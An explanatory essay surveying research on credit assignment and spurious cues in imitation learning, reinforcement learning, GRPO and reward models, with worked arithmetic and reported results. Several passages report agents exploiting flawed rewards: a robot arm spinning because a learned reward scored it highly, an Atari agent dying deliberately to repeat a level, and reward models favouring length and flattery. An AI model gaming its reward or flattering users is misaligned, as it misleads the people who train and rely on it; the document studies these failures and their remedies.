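Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, address two kinds of missing information at once. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the records omit. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know at the time, also change the final price. The method uses earlier history to filter out this noise and to infer what the staff knew. It outperformed the alternatives in a simulation of ticket pricing and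 in three simulated robot tasks, while ordinary cloning priced tickets little better than at random. However, the method assumes that the noise adds to the action and that its effects end after a known number of steps, which users generally can't verify.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in a simulated four-legged robot crossing a windy maze. The wind disturbs the robot's compass, and cloned policies that rely on the compass steer into walls when the wind changes direction. Methods that leave out the compass produce policies that navigate by position and movement.

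### Robots and cars in 2026

*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding past camera images to the current one on a real two-armed robot. All four tasks required memory, such as searching drawers for a key without reopening those already checked. The past images lowered the success rate in two tasks, from 11% to 0% in the drawer search and from 40% to 25% in a task that involved moving marshmallows. They raised the rate in the other two, from 0% to 5% and from 6.5% to 21%. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper.

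In a simulated task, the robot had to type a password and remember how many buttons it had pressed. Sobol Mark and colleagues tried to help by training its network to predict the correct count. Predictions improved on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the main problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert recordings contain few of them. In one real task, enough extra demonstrations closed the gap, as Spencer and colleagues would predict. Showing the robot only key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, instead of the full history raised average success on the four real tasks from 13% to 54%.

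*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background went with horizontal pulls. The background was always white in the tests, so the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded only 44% of the time.

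One diagnostic method trained a classifier to distinguish failures from successes and identified the stacked book as the cause of the failures. The classifier could not use the background to distinguish them because the same background appeared in both. Another method traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Rebalancing the training data based on this finding raised the success rate to 84%.

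A driving program can infer what to do from the car's own motion, much as it can from the brake light. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a program's current camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. Without any view of other traffic, the program still scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, compared with 93.7 with its cameras. In most of the cases they examined where it stopped for a red light or before a crossing, the car was already braking when the test began. NAVSIM requires only a four-second plan, so the initial braking is a strong clue that the car should stop.

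Scores fell much more on two benchmarks where the program had to keep responding to the results of its own driving. A program that ignored traffic would lose very little of its NAVSIM score, though the NAVSIM result doesn't show that ordinary driving programs do this. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge in such systems and says that giving them language models may introduce new shortcuts.

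### Emergencies and penalties

Emergency actions are rare in demonstrations, so their causes are the hardest for a clone to identify. If a driver makes one emergency stop in 1,000 trips, 10,000 recorded trips contain about ten, so a clone has about as few examples to learn from as an agent with ten penalties. Training also puts little pressure on the clone to learn the real cause, because getting all ten stops wrong hardly changes its average prediction error.

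The comparison with penalties is limited, however, because the clones received no penalties during training. A competent driver's recordings contain the emergency stop but not the collision it prevented, so a clone can't learn from them how bad the collision would have been. So these experiments can't show whether a severe penalty would make a learner more or less likely to attribute it to the wrong feature.

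The search for the right features would also take longer if it relied only on rare penalties. It needed only tens of episodes in tasks where the total reward reflected how well each policy performed. If a policy that used the wrong features crashed in one episode out of 100, the program might need hundreds of episodes to see a single crash.

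## Reinforcement learners facing catastrophes and coincidental cues

A program that learns to drive by reinforcement has collisions during training, whereas recordings of a competent driver contain none. What it learns from a collision depends on how its training method distributes the penalty among its actions. The simplest methods penalize every action the agent took in the episode.

### How one penalty spreads over an episode

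Many reinforcement learners use a method called a policy gradient. The agent plays an episode, adds up its rewards to get the return G, and then changes its policy according to

change ∝ Σₜ G × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that would raise it. Every action in the episode therefore becomes more likely after a positive return and less likely after a negative one.

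Suppose an episode has 50 steps and ends in a penalty of −1,000, which the action at step 20 caused by itself. The same −1,000 multiplies all 50 terms, so the update pushes down the 49 innocent actions as hard as the guilty one. (The resulting changes in probability can differ, because ∇ log π is larger for actions that were unlikely.)

Over many episodes, these errors tend to cancel. If one of the irrelevant steps is an even choice between left and right, 100 penalised episodes contain about 50 turns each way. The pushes against left and right mostly offset each other, typically leaving a surplus of about ten on one side, while the action that caused the penalty receives all 100. After a single penalty, nothing has cancelled, so the learner is pushed away from the irrelevant turn as strongly as from the real cause.

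*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes such methods as crediting an action with whatever comes after it. The estimates are right on average but vary so much that the agent needs a lot of experience. A common refinement ignores rewards that came before an action, since the action can't have affected them. Another is discounting, which shrinks a reward by a constant factor for each step of delay. With a typical factor of 0.99, a penalty at step 50 counts 61% as much against the action at step 1 as against the action at step 50. Discounting therefore puts more blame on recent actions, whether or not they caused the penalty.

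### Baselines, value functions and hindsight

A baseline estimates the return that the agent could expect before it acted. Subtracting the baseline from the actual return assigns blame to an action only if the return was lower than expected. A learned value function can estimate the expected return after each action as well as before it.

Suppose the agent takes the action that causes the penalty in one episode out of 1,000, and there are no other rewards. Its expected return is −1 until step 20 and −1,000 afterwards. With perfect estimates, each step's update would be multiplied as follows.

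| Method | Steps 1–19 | Step 20 | Steps 21–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return only | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Return minus baseline | −999 | −999 | 0 |
| Value after the action minus value before it | 0 | −999 | 0 |

The baseline removes blame from the later steps, because the disaster was already certain by then. The earlier steps still get blamed, because the disaster was as unexpected at step 1 as at step 20. Comparing values before and after each action removes the blame from both groups of steps.

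However, the agent has to learn these values from the same few penalties. The parcel robot has fallen only once, and that example includes the wet floor, the red sign and the open door. Its value function could attach the low value to any of them. A value function can therefore help attribute a penalty to fewer steps and still attribute it to the wrong feature.

Mesnard and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that ordinary baselines can't separate skill from luck. In their example, Alice plays football badly with children she has never met, and her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. A policy gradient would make all of Alice's mistakes more likely. A baseline wouldn't prevent this, because Alice couldn't know before the game how good Megan was. Their method, counterfactual credit assignment, estimates the expected return using information from later in the episode.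 Given Megan's skill, a win was likely however Alice played, so Alice's actions get little credit. The method could likewise avoid blaming an agent for a penalty that somebody else caused.

The later information must be independent of the action being judged, given the situation. If it reveals the action, the baseline can account for the whole outcome, so the agent attributes everything to luck and learns nothing. To prevent this, one network summarises the episode, another tries to predict the action from the summary, and training discourages summaries that make the prediction easier. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the summary meets the condition exactly, the method's estimates are right on average and vary no more than those of an ordinary baseline.

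In the 50-step example, a summary for judging step 5 could include the action at step 20, because the agent's choices after step 5 count as luck in that judgment. An ideal version of the method would then clear step 5 of blame after one episode.

The main test was a game with three rooms. The agent could pick up a key in the first, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third for 1 point if it had the key. In the harder version, each apple was worth 1 point in some episodes and 10 in others, so the total from apples was either 10 or 100 points, which made the effect of the key hard to detect. A standard method with a learned value function needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to open the door quickly and reliably. It also outperformed the method that Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) introduced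 in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, which estimates how relevant an action was to an outcome that has already happened.

In a simpler task with very little randomness, the new method did slightly worse than a plain policy gradient, because its summaries still revealed something about the action and it attributed some of the outcome to luck. The experiments show that hindsight can filter out noise, but they used frequent rewards rather than rare penalties. An agent that had received only one penalty would have very little data for training the summary network.

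### Severity under group normalisation

Developers train many language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that came out with the DeepSeekMath model in 2024. The model answers the same prompt several times, often eight, and a checker scores each attempt. GRPO then converts each score R into an advantage:

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean score and σ its standard deviation. The advantage multiplies the update for every token in the attempt, a token being a word or part of one.

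Suppose seven attempts score 0 and the eighth receives a penalty of −P. The mean is −P/8 and the population standard deviation is √7 × P/8, so the penalised attempt's advantage is

(−P + P/8) / (√7 × P/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

P cancels out, so a penalty of 1,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The other seven attempts get about +0.38 each in both cases. Some programs use the sample standard deviation instead, which gives the penalized attempt −2.47 for any P.

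If m of the G attempts in a group receive the penalty, each of those m attempts gets an advantage of −√((G − m)/m). The magnitude of this advantage increases as the penalty becomes rarer within the group.

| Penalised attempts out of eight | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 |
| 2 | −1.73 |
| 4 | −1.00 |
| 7 | −0.38 |

A single penalised attempt in a group of 64 would get an advantage of −7.94. *SPPO* (2026) derives the same relationship for right and wrong answers. When the success rate is p, a failure's advantage is −√(p/(1 − p)).

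Rare failures don't necessarily dominate training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when scores take only two values, the update from a whole group of attempts is proportional to the standard deviation of those scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a group split seven to one and 0.5 for an even split, so the even split changes the model more. When all the attempts score the same, there is no update. If a penalty occurs in one attempt out of 1,000 and the scores don't otherwise differ, 99.2% of groups of eight produce no update.

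The severity of a penalty matters when the attempts also differ in other ways, but not in the way a designer would want. Suppose four attempts succeed and score 1, three fail and score 0, and one receives a penalty.

| Penalty | Successful attempts | Failed attempts | Penalised attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| −1,000 | +0.379 | +0.376 | −2.65 |

Making the penalty 1,000 times larger increases the push against the penalised attempt by only a third. It also nearly erases the difference between success and failure, and the failed attempts now become more likely.

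The same scaling can turn a tiny difference into a large update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes groups in which every attempt failed, so the attempts' rewards differed only in a small bonus for accurate predictions. The designers had kept the bonus small, but normalisation cancelled that setting and scaled it up to full size.

One repair, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by σ. In the first example, the penalised attempt's advantage would then be −0.875 for a penalty of 1 and −875 for a penalty of 1,000, so it would again reflect the penalty's severity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this repair because the division gives the largest advantages to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. But the division helped in a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, where ordinary GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, on which successes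 are rare, while Dr. GRPO made little progress on them.

The choice may matter little in ordinary training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Two runs with Dr. GRPO reached final accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for the standard version. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division helped when scores were noisy and close together, but had little effect when they were sparse and reliable. None of these tests involved a penalty far larger than the other rewards.

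### What happens to the innocent steps

The unpenalised attempts in a group provide some protection against false blame. If all eight attempts take the same harmless step in the same context, the seven pushes of +0.38 cancel the single push of −2.65. If m of the other seven attempts share the step, the net push is −(7 − m)/√7. Under GRPO, a step therefore receives more blame the fewer unpenalised attempts share it. This rule is reasonable, but a harmless step that happens to occur only in the penalised attempt receives the full −2.65.

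*TTPO* (2026) notes that this protection disappears in methods that apply GRPO only to failed attempts. It therefore penalises only half of the tokens in a failed attempt, chosen mainly for the low probability the model had given them.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the harm from penalizing steps that were not at fault. They gave small language models mathematics questions, kept the questions that produced both right and wrong answers in eight attempts, and made a single GRPO update for each question from the same starting model. The update should have made the right answers more likely, but for many questions it hardly did, and for some it made them less likely. When the researchers removed the penalties and kept only the rewards, the likelihood of the right answers generally rose much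 more, in many cases several times as much.

The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Penalising such an answer also penalises the correct reasoning in it. Removing all penalties lowered average test performance by 1.3%, so Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens that did most to lower the likelihood of right answers. This improved results for models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools and finds that wrong actions the model had considered unlikely do more to lower the likelihood of right answers.

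### Penalties that wear off

Before these methods existed, researchers who gave game-playing programs severe penalties ran into a different problem. The programs learned to avoid disaster and then forgot the danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016). They worked with deep Q-networks, programs that train a neural network on stored past experiences to estimate action values.

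Once such a program learns to avoid a disaster, it stops collecting new examples of it, and the old ones drop out of the store or become a tiny share of it. The program continues to train on safe situations, and because one network estimates all the values, this training also changes its estimates for dangerous situations. Eventually it tries the fatal action again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the examples that contain it still disappear or become rare.

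Avoidance removed the evidence for both the network and the dogs. The network's estimates drifted, but the dogs kept jumping at the buzzer long after the shocks had ended.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which a player on a hill earns more points for standing higher but falls off if it goes too far. The solution is to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. The network soon learned a good policy, but with more training it came to always move right.

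Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that learns to recognise danger. Whenever a disaster occurs, the program labels all the states in the last few steps as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. It never discards the dangerous examples, and half of the second network's training examples come from them. The network's danger score F then lowers the value of entering a state:

target = reward + best value in the next state − λ × F(next state)

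where λ sets the strength of the fear. The researchers also prove a limit on the harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states at most a share ε of the time, accurate fear lowers the average reward by no more than λε. With λ at 40, as in the hill game, and ε at 0.001, that is at most 0.04 per step.

When the program learned to fear the last five steps before a disaster, it stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. It also did far better than the ordinary network at the pole-balancing task Cart-Pole and scored higher in three Atari games, though in one of them, Seaquest, it died about as often as the ordinary network. Simply training more often on the remembered disasters did not help in the researchers' trials.

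The number of steps labelled before a fall mattered. In Cart-Pole, a pole five steps from falling often can't be recovered, so labelling only those steps marked the consequences of the mistake and missed the mistake itself. Labelling 20 steps gave better results. The wider label includes more states that didn't contribute to the fall, but it has to reach back far enough to include the mistake.

Safe examples can correct some of the false blame. Because half of the second network's examples come from each group, a state equally common in both gets a score of about 0.5, even if disaster follows it only once in 1,000 times. The scores show which states are relatively dangerous but overstate how dangerous they are.

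### Letting a person block the action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent disasters entirely. One researcher watched a program play a slowed-down Atari game for about four and a half hours, replaced each disastrous action with a safe one before it took effect, and penalized the program for choosing it. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then took over from the researcher.

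The researchers defined the disasters themselves: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. The Blocker prevented every disaster in the first two games and cut deaths in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

For comparison, other programs were penalized for disasters but not blocked from causing them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward total a program could earn in an episode, so causing a disaster was never worthwhile. Space Invaders used a method that trims every reward to +1 or −1, so no single penalty could outweigh an episode's rewards. The programs that were only penalized had far fewer disasters than unsupervised programs, but they never stopped having them.

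To find out why, Saunders and colleagues took a program that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted a disaster. They tested it with learning switched on and off, and had it either sample its actions as usual or always take the most probable one.

| Attempted disasters per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
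| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning reduced the attempts, and then making the program always choose its most probable action eliminated them. With learning on, the trained program's probability of taking a disastrous action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. This is good evidence that continued learning, not just random exploration, caused the repeated mistakes.

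An early version of the Blocker worked well in Road Runner until the program had played 16 million frames. The program then learned that dying in the top right corner of the screen let it repeat the first level for extra points. The Blocker's training data contained few examples like this, and it didn't classify the situation as dangerous. Correcting mistakes in the training labels took 20 minutes and cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

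Human supervision also takes longer when disasters are rare. The Blocker for Pong needed 120 examples of disastrous actions. One observation in 166 provided an example, and the supervisor spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, so collecting the examples took about four hours. A program that had already learned to avoid the danger would attempt a disaster about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days.

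In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) collected examples of failure from earlier versions of an agent, which failed much more often. Their simulated humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes after training, so they used its earlier falls to train a network to predict which starting positions were risky. When they tested the finished humanoid from the riskiest positions, it fell after a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The approach assumes that an agent's early failures resemble its later ones. It also predicts where the agent will fail without identifying which action is at fault.

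### Shields that remember exact mistakes

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, used a simpler kind of memory. Their program records each disastrous action and the state in which it happened in a table, and a shield then permanently blocks that action in that state. Unlike a neural network, the table doesn't change when the program learns something else.

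The test used a grid world where reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. About 94% of episodes had no lava. In the others, the program couldn't see the lava but received a code that identified the layout, so it could learn about each layout only by experience. The shielded program never repeated a mistake and soon found the best route. A standard program without a shield mostly learned not to move, although some runs found the best route. When ten programs shared one table, they learned about ten times faster than when each had its own.

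Standing still can be a reasonable choice for a program that hasn't learned to tell the layouts apart, even though it looks like overbroad blame. Leaving aside the small rewards for each step, a trip is worth making only if the chance of hitting lava is below about 1%. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that the program stopped moving because it kept repeating mistakes, and that the shielded program kept moving because it didn't repeat them.

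The shield works only if the program can identify the action that caused the disaster. Shperberg and colleagues assume that it is given this information, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They note that the first step may already make disaster certain, in which case a program that recorded the last action would block a harmless action and repeat the one that caused the disaster. They suggest running a simulator backwards to find the point where disaster became unavoidable, or asking experts, as accident investigators do. Later work on language agents takes up the simulator idea by rerunning recorded failures.

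The methods differ greatly in how much they blame after one disaster.

| Method | What it blames | How it locates the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | Every action in the episode | It doesn't |
| Intrinsic fear | Every state in the last few steps, and similar states | The designer chooses how many steps |
| Human blocking | The blocked action, and similar actions | A person recognises the danger |
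| Recorded shield | One action in one state | Somebody supplies the answer |

An agent that assigns blame more narrowly is free to do more, but it needs better information about the cause and learns less from each disaster. The grid world had about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, and an agent that records exact mistakes in a table has to learn about each dangerous one separately. Intrinsic fear and the Blocker use networks that can generalise to new situations, but they may generalise from the wrong feature.

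### Superstitious programs

In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) reported behaviour that reminded them of Skinner's pigeons. They trained a standard reinforcement learner on Invest, a game in which the player collects coins and can give some to three bankers. Each banker disappears and later returns with a profit. The green one turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one 5 into 10 after 90.

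All five programs they trained adopted the same odd routine. They collected the coins, paid the green banker, ran to a far corner on the right and waited there until the banker returned. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting beside the banker would have let them invest again sooner. The researchers assume that each program had once wandered off after investing, received the profit in its corner, and learned to go back there.

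They also offer another explanation, which fits the evidence better. Walking to the corner took roughly as long as the banker's delay, so the programs could have used the walk to time the delay. If coincidence alone had determined the spot, the five programs should have ended up in scattered places, but all of them went to the far right, where the walk was long. A program can use a walk to predict when its money will arrive without having learned that the walk produces the money.

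The researchers didn't run a test that could distinguish these explanations, such as changing the banker's delay or keeping the program out of the corner after it invested. Like Skinner's original account, the label is therefore based on a repeated, useless action and a plausible story about how it began.

The game provides clearer evidence of an error about penalties. Paying a banker costs points immediately, while the profit comes later. Early in training, the programs invested at random and scored fairly well. They then stopped paying the bankers, starting with the slowest to return (blue, then red, then green), and their scores fell. Later they resumed paying only the green banker, whose profit of 2 points per 30 steps is half the rate of the red banker's 8 points per 60. The trained programs averaged 69.6 points, compared with 190.1 for the best of six planning programs that used the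 game's rules to look ahead.

Game developers have also worried about superstition when players share rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes programs for a team sports game in which every player on a team received a penalty whenever the opponents made progress, so a player could lose points for something it had no part in. The developers called their programs susceptible to superstition and trained them on larger batches of experience, which makes coincidences more likely to cancel out. They describe the larger batches as a precaution and don't report any particular superstition.

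### A language model that learned the wrong cue

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, provide stronger evidence of learning from a coincidence, because they inserted the false cue themselves and then tested its effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that could search the web or run Python code, on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from code. They used GRPO for 30 training steps, with eight attempts per question, and rewarded only correct final answers.

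In each training run, one irrelevant cue appeared in all the factual questions and in none of the mathematics problems. The cue was a label that looked like a web-index entry, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. After training, the model was given the same mathematics problems with and without the cue, which isolates the cue's effect.

| Cue during training | Searches on hard problems, without → with cue | Searches on school problems, without → with cue |
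|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Reference tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without a cue, adding one to the test problems raised searches by less than two points. The extra searches didn't always lead to wrong answers. The model solved 83.0% of the school problems with the web-index label and 84.4% without it, so someone checking only the final answers could easily have missed the shortcut.

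In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added programming-related cues to the mathematics problems. These cues didn't increase the model's use of Python on factual questions beyond differences that also appeared in models trained without a cue. The researchers attribute this to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the mathematics problems.

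The way GRPO works makes this plausible. When attempts that used a search were right and the others were wrong, the update made searching more likely in response to the whole prompt, including the cue. If running code brought little improvement, the updates did little to make it more likely, and so did little to link it to the cue.

The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers put the programming cues on the factual questions, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points, although the model had mastered searching. When they put the search cues on the mathematics problems, Python use on factual questions rose by at most 2.2 points. A shortcut therefore formed only when the model had mastered a tool that the cue already suggested. But the model mastered only one of the two tasks, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of mastery from that of other differences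 between searching and programming.

The effect also depended on what share of the examples with the cue were factual questions. For the answer-format instruction, searches on hard problems rose by 21.7 points when all of these examples were factual questions, by about 12 points when 80% or 90% were, and not at all when 70% were. This looks like a threshold, but Yang and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so its exact position is uncertain.

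To remove the shortcut, they subtracted 0.5 points for each unnecessary tool call, while a correct answer earned 1 point. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. The search rate on mathematics problems then fell to 0.3% or less for all three cues. Accuracy on problems with a cue rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points on the hard set and 6 to 10 on the school set.

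Normalisation affects this penalty too. If all eight attempts are correct and only one makes an unnecessary call, that attempt's advantage is −2.65, and it would be the same if the penalty were 0.05. The size of the penalty matters only when attempts also differ in correctness. With a penalty of 0.5 per unnecessary call, a correct answer with one such call still scores higher than a wrong answer with none, but a correct answer with two scores the same as that wrong answer.

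Yang and colleagues report the penalty's effects only for the mathematics tests, so their results don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it. If the penalty made the model search less in general, that would be a new case of overbroad blame.

The model learned its false cue from reward, because searching on questions that carried the cue earned it points. The penalty was the remedy. A judge assessed each call separately and penalised every one it considered unnecessary, so the penalty was neither rare nor vague. A rare penalty for a whole attempt could plausibly produce the reverse error. If the only penalised attempt in a group of eight was also the only one to use a tool, the update would make the model less likely to use that tool on similar prompts, and a shared cue can make prompts similar. Yang and colleagues did not test this case.

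## Reward models and refusals: shortcuts in trained language models

In the tool-use experiment, a program could check whether each answer was correct. Much of what people want from a language model, such as a clear explanation, cannot be checked this way. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores to train the language model. If the reward model links people's preferences to the wrong features of the answers, its scores penalise the wrong features.

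### From comparisons to scores

Comparing two answers is easier than giving each one a number, so the training data usually consists of pairs in which somebody has marked the better answer. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers B to A:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

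Equal scores give B a 50% probability of being chosen, and a 2-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible.

The pairs of answers used to train a reward model show which answer people chose, but not why. If the better answer is usually also longer, giving longer answers higher scores makes the recorded choices more probable under the model, just as giving accurate answers higher scores does.

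A consistent error in a reward model does more harm than penalties that land on irrelevant steps by chance, because chance penalties mostly cancel out over many episodes. A reward model that has wrongly learned to deduct a point for left turns deducts it every time, so the effect accumulates. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores highest, which may be behaviour that was absent from the reward model's training data and that it scores wrongly.

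### Robots with accurate rewards and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, they used that reward to decide which of two recordings was better. They trained a reward model for each task on 52,326 such comparisons and tested it on comparisons between new recordings. They then trained one robot on the reward model's scores alone and another on the true reward.

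| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding (bring food to a patient's mouth) | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching (scratch a spot on a patient's arm) | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In Reacher, the robot trained on the learned reward learned to fold its arm and spin, which the reward model wrongly scored highly. The reward model gave this behaviour 45.0 points and the successful robot's behaviour only 3.4, while the true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6, respectively.

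The training data was probably less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The total, 52,326, is exactly the number of pairs that 324 recordings can form. Comparing the same recordings in more combinations adds no new situations, and few if any of the recordings showed a robot spinning at high speed.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the feeding robot's error. Let x be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. A correct reward would be −|x|, which is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where x is positive and −|x| equals −x. A reward model that learns −x therefore ranks those recordings correctly. But 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −20 and the learned one is +20, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

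This reward model relied on the right feature but learned the wrong relationship between it and the reward, so removing irrelevant features didn't help. Removing them did help in Reacher, where the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. There, the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds as inputs, and high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings. The robot's performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues left in more of these distractor features.

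Test accuracy was a poor predictor of these failures. In one experiment, the simulated judge skipped every pair in which both recordings were bad. The resulting reward model had test accuracy at least as high as one trained with a judge who compared every pair, but the robot trained with it did far worse. A developer who discards comparisons between two failed attempts could make the same mistake, since those comparisons show which failures are worse.

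Hiding a real cause from the reward model also sharply reduced success. In one version of the feeding task, success with the learned reward fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the food was hidden from the reward model, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food.

Chen and colleagues followed this up in 2024 with six small grid-world tasks. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. The researchers chose which recordings to compare by how much each would reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and sorted the recordings into a full ranking. In a task with lava,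 this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 and made failures much less common, but each average comes from only five runs and the statistical evidence is weak. The lava penalty was only −1, the same size as the reward for reaching the goal, so the task doesn't show what a severe penalty would do.

### Length, format and tone

Reward models for language can use length, formatting and tone in the same way. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) found that an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with the length of an answer, and less strongly with its tone and how much it flattered the user. Whether a feature such as length raises or lowers the score depends on the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models for mathematics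 gave longer solutions lower scores.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theoretical result that, under simplifying assumptions, reliance on such features can persist even with unlimited data. For example, longer answers may win more often on average, or length may accompany a real merit and get some of the credit for it. More data from the same source would repeat either pattern. Spencer and colleagues expected enough data to correct the clone that followed the brake light, but they meant data covering every combination of road conditions and brake light.

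Moya and colleagues study a remedy that adds the missing combinations as ties, which are pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in, say, length. Each answer in a tie is labeled the winner half of the time, so the reward model fits the tie best by scoring both equally. If its scores differ by m, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0 when m is 0, about 0.46 when m is 1 and 0.96 when m is 4. A tie that the model already scores correctly produces no correction, so choosing ties with large score differences gives a similar improvement with fewer of them. The method requires someone to know already how to change the irrelevant feature without changing the quality.

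### What each remedy has to know

Four other recent methods differ mainly in what their users must know in advance.

PRISM, a method from Ye and colleagues, needs a list of shortcuts. It measures length by counting characters and uses another language model, GPT-4o, to rate qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10. Training then penalises any correlation between these measurements and the reward model's scores. On RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences in content and style, the trained reward model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery.

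A correlation of zero may not be the right target. If careful answers tend to be longer, a perfect reward model would score longer answers higher on average. The better test is whether padding an answer raises its score. The listed qualities also include helpfulness, which a reward model presumably should reward.

**CROME depends on identifying the qualities that make an answer good.** *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to name the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite is an imperfect attempt at an intervention, because a clearer answer may also be longer. The method therefore also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels each pair a tie. Neither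 answer helps with the unrelated question, so the reward model has to learn, without anyone listing the shortcuts, that a difference in length or style alone does not make an answer better.

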